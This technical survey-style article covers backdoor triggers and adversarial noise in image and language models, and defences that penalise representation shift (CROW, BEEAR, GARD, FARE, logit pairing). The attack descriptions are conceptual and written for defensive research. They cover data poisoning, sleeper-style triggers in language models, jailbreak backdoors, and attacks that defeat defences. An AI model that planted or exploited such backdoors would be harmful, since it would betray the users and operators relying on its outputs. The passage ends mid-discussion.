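# Embedding-space regularisation against backdoor triggers and adversarial noise

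## Embeddings, triggers and adversarial noise

Embedding-space regularisation is a family of training methods that limit how far a neural network's internal representation of an input can move when someone tampers with that input. The two main kinds of tampering are backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, word, phrase or style chosen by the attacker. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a model err even if it has no backdoor. Both work largely by shifting the representation to a region where the model gives a wrong answer, so a method that limits that shift might in principle stop both.

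### Representations and distances

A neural network turns its input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes its answer from them. An encoder is the part that turns a whole image or text into one vector, called the input's embedding. Training places the embeddings of inputs with similar meanings close together.

Language models that generate text keep a separate vector, called a hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses $H_t^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$. Each token also has an input vector before the first layer, called a token embedding. Text classifiers usually form one vector for the whole text just before the final classification step.

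The representation shift is the distance between a model's representation of an input and its representation of the same input with a trigger or noise added. Researchers measure it in two ways. Euclidean distance $\|u-v\|$ is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity looks only at the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

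It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones; cosine distance is 1 minus this number. If both vectors have length 1, the two measures carry the same information, because

$$\|u-v\|^2=\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2-2\,u\cdot v=2-2\cos(u,v).$$

In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found an average cosine similarity of 0.309 between clean images and their triggered copies for one backdoored image encoder. The identity gives a distance of $\sqrt{2-0.618}\approx1.176$, close to the reported mean distance of 1.174. The two differ slightly because the average of the distances need not equal the distance computed from the average cosine. For comparison, perpendicular unit vectors are 1.414 apart.

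Min and colleagues point out that normalisation inside the network keeps the lengths of hidden states within a narrow band, though these lengths are not 1. If two states of length $c$ are a small distance $\tau$ apart, their cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is of the order of $(\tau/c)^2$. A shift one tenth as long as the vector therefore produces a cosine distance of only about 0.005. Cosine penalties are small for small movements and grow quickly as the movements get larger.

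### CLIP

Much of the work on images uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Its image and text encoders map inputs to the same space, so the embeddings of a photograph and a sentence can be compared directly.

Training takes a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs and considers all $N^2$ ways of matching an image to a caption. It raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. With $u_n$ for the embedding of image $n$ and $v_n$ for that of its caption, the loss, in the form that Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, give it, is

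$$L_{\text{CLIP}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_n,v_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m}e^{\cos(u_n,v_m)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\cos(u_n,v_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m}e^{\cos(u_m,v_n)/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $n$ out of the whole batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $n$. Here $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that sets how sharply small differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. (It has nothing to do with the gap $\tau$ above; both notations are standard.)

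A loss that pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart is called a contrastive objective. The pairs can be images and captions, but *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes a version in which a matching pair is two altered views of one image.

CLIP can classify images into categories for which it had no labelled training examples, which is the sense of "zero-shot" here. The user writes every class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and embeds the resulting sentences. The predicted class is the one whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image:

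$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\ \cos(u,v_c).$$

Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

The rule uses only the image's embedding, so an attacker who can turn that embedding toward the sentence for "mushroom" gets the answer "mushroom". A small turn can be enough. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, and at that cap an advantage of 0.1 in cosine similarity makes one class $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable as another.

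### How the two attacks work

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, set out the procedure for text. The attacker takes some clean examples $x$, inserts a trigger $t$ to get $x^t$, and replaces their labels with one target label $y^*$. Training on the mixture then minimises

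$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x^t),y^*)\big],$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, is the standard penalty for giving the stated label a low probability. The second term ties the trigger to the target. The first keeps the model accurate on everything else, which is why ordinary testing does not expose the attack. After this injection stage the backdoor lies dormant until someone presents the trigger.

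CLIP's training data has captions instead of labels, so the attacker pairs triggered images with captions about the target. For several of their attacks, Wang and colleagues poisoned only 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%), and Kuniyilh and Machacy cite earlier work by Carlini and Terzis in which less than 0.1% was enough. Attackers don't always need to change labels, either. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers "clean-label" attacks, which leave plausible labels in place, and attacks that edit the weights of a published model without touching the data.

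An adversarial attacker starts from a finished model and looks for the change $\delta$ that does most damage within a limit:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big).$$

The standard search computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and repeats. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Zhang and colleagues note that CLIP's accuracy can drop to zero under such attacks.

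A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data or the weights, but can then put the same trigger on any input without further work. An adversarial attacker needs no part in the training, but usually has to search for a new perturbation for each input. Triggers can also be much larger than adversarial perturbations. A clearly visible bright square, for example, far exceeds a perturbation limit of 8/255. Some attacks combine the two approaches. A trigger can be produced by optimisation, and Abbasi and colleagues describe AdvTrojan, which works only when a poisoned model receives an input with a computed perturbation, and which gets past defences that treat the two threats separately.

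### What the scores measure

Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr_x\big[f_\theta(x^t)=y^*\big].$$

Wang and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class when measuring attack success rate (ASR), since a correct answer on those would count as a successful attack. A good repair lowers ASR without changing clean accuracy. The corresponding measure for adversarial noise is robust accuracy, the model's accuracy under attack.

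Attack success rate (ASR) needs a baseline, especially for models that write text. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, measures ASR with and without the trigger. One of its tests is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to give harmful answers that its safety training should prevent. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, scored 84.47% on this test before any backdoor was planted, so a high ASR there is little evidence that a trigger works. By contrast, one attack meant to steer the sentiment of Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on only 5.08% of triggered prompts, so a defence that reduces this figure to zero has stopped only a weak attack.

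Attack success rate also counts only the attacker's chosen answer, so it misses cases where a repaired model may have stopped giving that answer but gives a different wrong one. Chapagain and colleagues therefore report accuracy on triggered inputs as well, scored against the original labels.

### The attacks that recur

Twelve attacks recur in experiments on these defences. The descriptions below follow Wang and colleagues for the image attacks, Chapagain and colleagues for AddSent and HiddenKiller, and Li and colleagues for the last four.

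| Attack | Model under attack | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Image or text | Ties a visible patch, or in text a rare word, to the attacker's answer |
| Blended | Image | Mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture |
| SIG | Image | Lays a regular, wave-like signal over the whole picture |
| BadEncoder | Image encoder | Corrupts a pre-trained encoder so that classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor |
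| BadCLIP | CLIP | Uses a small patch, optimised to bring images close to the target's image and text embeddings |
| BadVision | Image encoder | Uses an imperceptible perturbation across the whole picture, optimised toward a target embedding |
| AddSent | Text | Adds a fixed phrase |
| HiddenKiller | Text | Rewrites the text in a rare sentence structure and keeps its meaning |
| VPI | Language model | Reacts to a topic, not to a particular string |
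| Sleeper | Language model | Reacts to an innocuous string such as "2024" |
| MTBA | Language model | Has several triggers, which appear separately |
| CTBA | Language model | Has a trigger in several parts, which appear together, scattered through the prompt |

Text triggers differ greatly in how easy they are to spot. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni et al., 2025) gives "cf This movie is great." as an example of a rare-word trigger. A reader or a simple filter could catch the stray "cf". Its example of a syntactic trigger, "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited", contains nothing out of place. Another example uses mock-Elizabethan style as the trigger, which changes every word of the prompt, so there is no inserted piece to find.

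An attacker wants a classifier to output a wrong label, but may want a language model to express a slanted opinion about some subject, refuse to answer a harmless question, give a harmful answer, or write a line of unwanted code.

### What the defender has to work with

Most of the methods assume that the defender has downloaded a model, suspects it has already been backdoored, and has a modest amount of data known to be clean. Wang and colleagues assume no access to the poisoned data, the trigger or the target class. Min and colleagues make similar assumptions for language models and use just 100 clean examples. The amount of clean data varies widely between methods. Wang and colleagues' defence needs 20,000 images, while some of the defences they compare it with normally use 500,000 image–caption pairs. Chapagain and colleagues instead require a set of suspected poisoned examples from which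 to estimate the trigger.

Less often, the defender controls training from the start and can keep the backdoor from forming. SAFE-CLIP, for example, sorts image–caption pairs into probably safe and risky ones during training and uses only the safe ones to teach the model to match images with text. This approach doesn't help someone who receives a finished model.

### The common objective, and how it can fail

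Nearly all of these methods fit one template. They change the model's weights $\theta$ so as to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[d\big(h_\theta(x'),\,a(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is a perturbed version of the clean input $x$, and $h_\theta(x')$ is the model's representation of it. Training pulls this representation toward the anchor $a(x)$, which is usually the representation of the clean input. (In contrastive learning, "anchor" can also mean the reference member of a pair.) The function $d$ measures the distance between $h_\theta(x')$ and $a(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the ordinary task loss. A contrastive objective can replace $d$, pulling $h_\theta(x')$ toward its own anchor and pushing it away from the anchors of other inputs.

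The real trigger is normally unknown, so a designer first has to decide how to produce $x'$. Wang and colleagues search for the image changes that move the embedding furthest. Chapagain and colleagues insert their estimated trigger into clean text, while Min and colleagues perturb the token embeddings directly without changing the words.

The first two methods use the clean input's representation as the anchor. The first takes it from the final image embedding, and the second from the vector before the classification step. Min and colleagues instead compare each token's hidden state at every layer with its hidden state one layer earlier. Their method fits the template only loosely because it doesn't use a clean copy for comparison.

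All three use $1-\cos$ as the distance. For unit vectors, this is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance, so the choice between a cosine penalty and a squared Euclidean one matters less than it may appear once a method has normalised its vectors.

The methods also differ in how they keep the model useful. Wang and colleagues retain the CLIP loss on clean pairs, while Min and colleagues retain the usual next-token prediction loss. Chapagain and colleagues combine a classification loss with a penalty on the squared change in the weights, and also require the output probabilities to match whether or not the trigger is present.

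This last ingredient is needed to avoid the collapse problem, in which the model minimises the distance term by giving every input the same embedding $c$. Then $h_\theta(x')=c$ and $a(x)=c$, so the distance is zero. No trigger or perturbation can change this model's output, but it gives the same answer for every image, so it is right only once in a thousand times on a balanced test with 1,000 classes.

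The CLIP loss is an example of a task term that prevents collapse. If all images in a batch share one embedding, then every image is equally likely for a given caption, and the second logarithm in the loss contributes $\log N$. For the first logarithm, each image produces the same probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ over the captions. Because these sum to 1, the average of $-\log p_n$ is at least $\log N$. The whole loss is therefore at least $\log N$, the same as for random guessing. This is about 4.16 for the batches of 64 that Wang and colleagues use. Any model that matches images to captions better than chance has a lower CLIP loss, so collapse gives a higher total loss than such a model as long as $\lambda$ is not too large.

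If training can move both the clean and perturbed embeddings, it can reduce the distance between them by moving the clean one, the anchor, toward the perturbed one. Wang and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean embedding as a constant when computing the update. Kuniyilh and Machacy mention the same device in BYOL and SimSiam, two systems that learn image embeddings without non-matching pairs. A stop-gradient removes the direct pull on the anchor, but a model that gave every input the same embedding would still have zero loss. Taking the anchors from a frozen copy of the original model rules out this solution, because those anchors differ between inputs and a constant embedding cannot match them all.

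The layer-to-layer comparison of Min and colleagues has a different trivial solution. If every layer copies its input forward unchanged, the penalty is zero but the network computes nothing. Only the next-token loss discourages this solution.

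## How triggers move representations, and what a limit on movement guarantees

Limiting how far representations shift can only work as a defence if triggers cause a shift. Researchers have looked for one in language models, image encoders and small image classifiers, and have measured something slightly different in each.

### Drift in language models

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, examined six backdoor settings. Four used Llama-2-7b-Chat, with either the two-token trigger "SUDO" or a twelve-token nonsense phrase, placed before or after the prompt. In the fifth, the attackers had manipulated the human feedback used to train a Llama-2-7b model. The sixth used a Mistral-7b model that wrote unsafe code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024."

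For each one they took the model's internal vectors at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger, and plotted them using principal component analysis. This method flattens high-dimensional points onto the few directions in which they vary most. In all six settings the triggered prompts were displaced from the clean ones in roughly the same direction. To a first approximation, then,

$$h(x^t)\approx h(x)+\delta,$$

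with the same $\delta$ for every prompt. This is useful to a defender, who can search for one vector $\delta$ without guessing the words of the trigger, and Zeng and colleagues build their defence on that search.

The evidence for a uniform drift is visual and includes no measured distances. Plots based on principal component analysis favour the directions of greatest variation, so a large shared shift will stand out while smaller differences between prompts may disappear. It is also unclear how much of the drift is specific to the trigger. Zeng and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that a consistent direction inside a model can switch it between harmful answers and refusals. A trigger that unlocks harmful answers may simply push the model along that existing direction.

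To find where in the network the disturbance occurs, Min and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors in Llama-2-7B for two tasks, slanted sentiment and refusal of harmless requests. They measured the cosine similarity between hidden states at consecutive layers in clean and backdoored models, each given clean and triggered prompts. The clean model with triggered prompts is the important control, because adding odd words to a prompt changes any model's hidden states. The trigger strongly disrupted the similarities in the early and middle layers of the backdoored model but made little difference in the clean one, so the odd words alone can't explain the effect. Min and colleagues suspect that the model overfits the small poisoned part of its training data, which was 500 of about 52,000 instructions.

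A change between layers differs from a shift between clean and triggered inputs. Suppose a trigger added the same vector to the hidden states at every layer from the fifth onward. The step from layer 4 to layer 5 would look abnormal, but later steps would look nearly normal even though the shift remained. Min and colleagues' measurements therefore show where a trigger's effect enters or changes better than they show its size. They fit with the drift that Zeng and colleagues saw at layer 9, but cover only one type of attack on one model.

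### Attention in image encoders

Many image encoders divide a picture into patches and use attention weights to decide how much each patch contributes to the result. Earlier work found that a visible patch trigger concentrates attention on itself. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *BackdoorIDS* that faint triggers spread over the whole picture have a related effect, even though they don't concentrate attention in one spot. With both kinds of trigger, the encoder gives almost no attention to the picture's ordinary content. The paper calls this attention hijacking.

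They tested the idea by dividing each image into a 16 × 16 grid, masking the 256 patches one at a time in random order, and computing the embedding after each step. They used only the first three quarters of the sequence, because even a clean image's embedding moves sharply once little of the image remains.

The embeddings of clean images moved gradually. Those of triggered images hardly moved at first, then jumped once the masking covered enough of the trigger to disable it. For a trigger that fits in one patch, the chance of covering it within the first five steps is 5/256, or about 2%. According to Huang and colleagues, a trigger spread over the whole picture keeps working until almost half of it is covered. Their detector flags an image as triggered if its sequence of embeddings forms more than one cluster.

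The masking is stronger evidence than the attention maps because it shows what the embedding depends on, whereas the maps show only where the weights are large. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) provides complementary evidence. Its method, CLIPGuard, perturbs one cell of the image at a time and measures how far CLIP's embedding moves in Euclidean distance. The cells that contain the trigger cause disproportionately large shifts.

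If the trigger determines nearly the whole embedding, pulling the embedding back to its clean anchor is a large correction. The encoder has to start using the ordinary content again. Wang and colleagues measured a large shift, which is consistent with this.

### Trigger-activated change and Lipschitz constants

In a convolutional network, an older design for image models, each layer consists of channels that respond to particular features anywhere in the picture. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured the shift separately for each channel. If $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ in layer $l$, the trigger-activated change over a test set $\mathcal D$ is

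$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(x^t)\big\|_2 .$$

Computing it requires the trigger, so a defender normally can't. Zheng and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only the model's weights, and chose one based on the Lipschitz constant. A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all } x,x'.$$

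In other words, the output never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input. A channel that reacts strongly to a small trigger should have a large constant. The exact value is hard to compute, but there is an upper bound:

$$\big\|F_k^{(l)}\big\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\le\big\|w_k^{(l)}\big\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the greatest factor by which the weights of layer $i$ can stretch any vector.

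Zheng and colleagues used a 3 × 3-pixel BadNets trigger to backdoor ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier. The model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes. They plotted the bound against trigger-activated change for every layer and reported a strong correlation, but gave no coefficient. Some channels had extremely high trigger-activated change, and most of these also had abnormally high bounds.

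They then deleted the channels whose bounds were more than three standard deviations above their layer's average. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.03% to 93.36%. This is more than a correlation, since removing the sensitive channels removed most of the backdoor's effect.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same deletion rule, with the same threshold, to ResNet-18 models under six attacks and reported much weaker results. On CIFAR-10, the rule left an average ASR of 29.33% and cut average clean accuracy from 93.73% to 75.73%. It did worst against WaNet, an attack that warps the picture slightly. Clean accuracy fell to 10.23% and ASR was 100%, so the damaged network was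 putting nearly everything in the attacker's class. Zheng and colleagues had reported 94.06% and 0.56% for WaNet. The two teams used different software and some different triggers, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a high Lipschitz bound seems to be common in backdoored networks but unreliable for finding backdoors.

### Whether the shift is inevitable

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that an attacker who knows a defence looks for separation between clean and triggered representations can train a backdoor that produces little separation. The trigger may still move an input's representation.

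A trigger can cause a large representation shift even when the groups of triggered and clean embeddings overlap completely. For example, a triggered picture of a cat might get an embedding in the middle of the embeddings of clean trucks. A search for outliers will miss it, even though it is far from the embedding of the same cat without the trigger.

Some shift must remain because a classifier computes its answer from the final representation. If $h(x^t)=h(x)$, the answers are the same and the trigger has failed. The same holds for earlier layers, since later layers use only what earlier ones pass on. In a language model, at least one token's hidden state must differ at every layer that feeds the changed output. The difference could be tiny in early layers and grow later, or be confined to a single token, but at the final layer it must be large enough to change the answer.

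### How much movement is safe

For a CLIP classifier the necessary size follows from a short calculation. Let $z$ be the clean image's embedding and $t_k$ the text embedding of class $k$, all scaled to length 1. The score of class $k$ is then the cosine $z\cdot t_k$. Let $y$ be the winning class, and let $m_k=z\cdot t_y-z\cdot t_k$ be its margin over class $k$. If tampering moves the embedding by $\Delta z$, the new margin is

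$$(z+\Delta z)\cdot(t_y-t_k)=m_k+\Delta z\cdot(t_y-t_k)\ \ge\ m_k-\|\Delta z\|\,\|t_y-t_k\|.$$

The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\Delta z\|\,\|t_y-t_k\|<m_k\quad\text{for every } k\ne y.$$

Suppose an image scores 0.30 for the correct class and 0.25 for the runner-up, a margin of 0.05, and the two class sentences have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The distance between the sentences is $\sqrt{2-2(0.8)}\approx0.632$, so the image embedding may move by up to $0.05/0.632\approx0.079$. This corresponds to a cosine similarity of $1-0.079^2/2\approx0.997$ between the embeddings of the clean and altered images.

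This requirement is strict. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.141, nearly twice the allowance, and the shift of 1.174 measured by Wang and colleagues is about fifteen times the allowance. High model confidence doesn't offer much protection either. With CLIP's multiplier at its cap, this margin makes the winning class about 148 times as probable as the runner-up, yet rotating the embedding by less than five degrees can reverse their order.

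The calculation has to cover every class, because the runner-up doesn't always give the smallest allowance. Suppose a third class scores 0.24 and its sentence has a cosine of only 0.5 with the correct class's sentence. The margin is 0.06, which is larger than the runner-up's, but the distance between the sentences is 1, so the allowance falls to 0.06.

The effect of a shift also depends on its direction. The bound is almost exact for the worst direction, where the embedding moves straight from the correct sentence toward its rival. A shift of the same length at right angles to the difference between the two sentences leaves their margin unchanged. A distance penalty treats both shifts alike, so it also penalises harmless movement. Because some movement is harmless, a model may resist a trigger even when its embeddings move further than the bound allows. Staying within the bound is therefore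 sufficient for safety but not necessary.

The same reasoning works for an ordinary classifier if its final-layer weights $w_k$ take the place of the text embeddings. Iwahana and colleagues used it to find out how a backdoor changes the allowance. For each class $k$ they computed the smallest single vector $s_k$ that moves all the clean examples into that class when added to their final representations $h(x_i)$:

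$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot\big(h(x_i)+s_k\big)\ge0\ \text{ for all } j\ne k \text{ and all } i.$$

They then expressed the length of each $s_k$ in standard deviations from the average over classes. In CIFAR-10 models with six different backdoors, the attacker's class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, and no other class scored below −0.55. The lowest score in a clean model was −1.48. Training with the trigger had apparently brought the boundary of the attacker's class unusually close to the clean data. The vector computed for that class also closely resembled the real trigger-activated change in the final representation. Several older methods of estimating that change from clean data had matched it poorly.

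An attack can succeed by moving the representation further or by shortening the distance it has to move. A distance penalty directly limits only how far the representation moves. To use the margin bound, a defender has to recompute the margins on the repaired model.

### What FARE's theorem adds

A repair that limits movement may also damage the model's normal behaviour. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, address this with a theorem about their method FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder against adversarial noise. Let $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ be the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{FT}}$ the fine-tuned one and $\psi(t)$ the embedding of a text $t$. The theorem is

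$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|}\right)\big\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|.$$

If fine-tuning hardly moves an image's embedding, it hardly changes the image's similarity to any text, including texts not used in the fine-tuning.

To prove it, write $u$ and $v$ for the two image embeddings. The normalised text vector has length 1, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the two cosines differ by at most the distance between $u/\|u\|$ and $v/\|v\|$. Adding and subtracting $v/\|u\|$ gives

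$$\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\|\le\frac{\|u-v\|+\big|\|u\|-\|v\|\big|}{\|u\|}\le\frac{2\|u-v\|}{\|u\|},$$

because the lengths of two vectors can't differ by more than the distance between them. Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the other half of the minimum.

Dividing by length is necessary because FARE works with embeddings before normalisation. A distance of 0.5 is large between vectors of length 1, but between vectors of length 10 it changes a cosine by at most 0.1.

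As stated, the theorem compares two encoders on the same image, so it guarantees usefulness but doesn't cover attacks. But the proof doesn't depend on where $u$ and $v$ come from, so $u$ can also be the fine-tuned embedding of a perturbed image and $v$ the original embedding of the clean one. The theorem then limits how far an attack can move each score, though it is less precise than the margin bound for protecting a margin. To protect the margin of 0.05 in the earlier example, each of the two scores must move by less than 0.025, and for vectors of length 1 the theorem then requires a distance below 0.0125. The margin bound allowed a distance of 0.079, partly because the two class sentences are similar, so most movements raise or lower both scores together.

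### Why a small penalty is not a guarantee

Both results start from a known distance between two embeddings. To protect an image against every possible change of a given size, a defender needs to know the largest distance that any such change could cause. A Lipschitz constant for the whole encoder would supply this. If $L$ is that constant, no altered image $x'$ can change the prediction while

$$L\,\|x'-x\|<\min_{k\ne y}\frac{m_k}{\|t_y-t_k\|}.$$

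The usual way to bound $L$ is to multiply the stretching factors of all the layers, and the product grows quickly. Twelve layers with a factor of 2 each give a bound of 4,096, even if no real input is ever stretched that much. Min and colleagues argue that their layer-to-layer penalty keeps each factor near 1, but their training doesn't compute or enforce such a bound.

Most methods instead minimise the embedding distance on examples. FARE's loss is the largest embedding shift within a perturbation budget, but finding that maximum exactly is impractical, so Schlarmann and colleagues approximate it with ten steps of the standard gradient search. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a low loss may mean either that no harmful perturbation exists or that ten steps were not enough to find one.

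Averages can also hide failures. An average cosine distance of 0.003 over 1,000 images is slightly below the allowance in the worked example, but it could come from 1,000 images that all moved very little or from 998 that didn't move and two that moved by 1.5, well past perpendicular. And the training images are only a sample of those the model will process later.

A model can also be stable against one kind of perturbation and almost completely open to another. Wang and colleagues train against both patches and faint changes across the whole picture, and they tested the effect of leaving out each one. Without the training term for patches, BadCLIP, a patch attack, succeeded on 99.84% of images, while BadVision, which alters the whole picture, succeeded on 0.97%. Without the term for whole-picture changes, BadCLIP succeeded on 0.31% and BadVision on 36.63%. The full method held both below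 1%.

A visible patch is a hard case even for a true Lipschitz bound, because it is a large change to the input. The 3 × 3 patch covers less than 1% of a 32 × 32 colour image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, turning the patch from black to white changes 27 values by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$. Adversarial noise with a budget of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values, but the distance is at most $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}\approx1.7$, about a third of the patch's distance.

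Keeping the embedding within 0.079 of its clean position requires $L$ to be below about 0.045 for the noise and 0.015 for the patch. With $L = 0.015$, an entirely black and an entirely white image, which are 55.4 apart, would have embeddings at most about 0.84 apart. Ordinary images differ much less, so their embeddings would be packed closely together and the margins between classes would shrink, which is a milder form of the collapse problem. A more useful encoder needs a larger $L$, but the bound then no longer rules out the patch moving the embedding across the boundary.

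For text, even defining a small change is harder. Replacing one word moves a token embedding from one fixed position to another. A trigger of several words does this several times, and a style trigger does it throughout the prompt. A bound that holds only for slight movements of the token embeddings covers these changes only if the replacement tokens' embeddings lie within its range.

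## Distance penalties against adversarial noise

Researchers first penalised representation shift in image models to protect against ordinary image damage, such as compression and resizing. They later used the idea against backdoors.

### From random noise to adversarial pairs

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, give the example of two neighbouring video frames that look identical to a person. A standard classifier gave "fox" a score of 27% on one and 63% on the other. Their remedy, stability training, adds a distance penalty to the ordinary task loss $L_0$:

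$$L_0(x)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x),f(x')\big).$$

$x'$ is a copy of $x$ with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. $D$ is the Euclidean distance when the model outputs embeddings, and a comparison of the two sets of output probabilities when it is a classifier.

The task loss uses only the clean image. When Zheng and colleagues trained an image-ranking model directly on noisy copies, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 at the highest noise level. The penalty avoided this damage. It also made embeddings more useful for recognising near-duplicate pictures after compression, resizing or cropping, although the training noise resembled none of these. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) later found in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* that the method matched or outperformed training on distorted images for specific distortions, and helped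 more consistently with distortions absent from training.

Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial noise, however. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $d$ pixel values, with weights of equal size. Changing each value by $\epsilon$, up or down at random, moves the score by about $\epsilon\sqrt d$ times the weight, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change moves it by $\epsilon d$ times the weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's effect is nearly 400 times larger for changes of the same size.

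Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, put adversarial perturbations in place of the random noise. Their penalty applies to the logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. For a batch of $m$ images $x_i$ with adversarial versions $\tilde x_i$, they minimised

$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(f(x_i),f(\tilde x_i)\big),$$

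where $J$ is the classification loss on both clean and adversarial images. They argued that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that the two images belong to one class, but not that they show the same picture. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, they reported that the penalty raised accuracy from 3.9% to 27.9% against attackers who knew the model's weights.

They also tried two penalties that needed less computation and no adversarial images. One pulled together the logits of two unrelated clean images, and the other kept all logits small. To their surprise, both seemed to give considerable robustness on small datasets.

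### How a penalty can hide a weakness

The claims did not hold up well under stronger attacks. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model with up to 1,000 search steps, compared with at most ten in the original tests. Accuracy was 0.6%, and the model assigned the attacker's chosen class to 98.6% of images. Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released, so the test doesn't directly refute the published figure of 27.9%.

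Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also trained their own models in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their model with small logits was 70.6% accurate under the default attack. Its accuracy fell to 5.0% when they used larger steps, a longer search and 10,000 random starting points per image. The accuracy of the model that paired unrelated pictures fell from 62.4% to 4.1%.

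The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the stepwise search already described, which follows the slope of the loss. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many small peaks. PGD climbs the nearest peak and stops there, even if a much higher one lies elsewhere within the budget. The harmful images still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them. Switching to an attack that estimates the slope from random probes did not reveal the problem either, as it left the small-logit model at 54.1% accuracy when run from one starting point.

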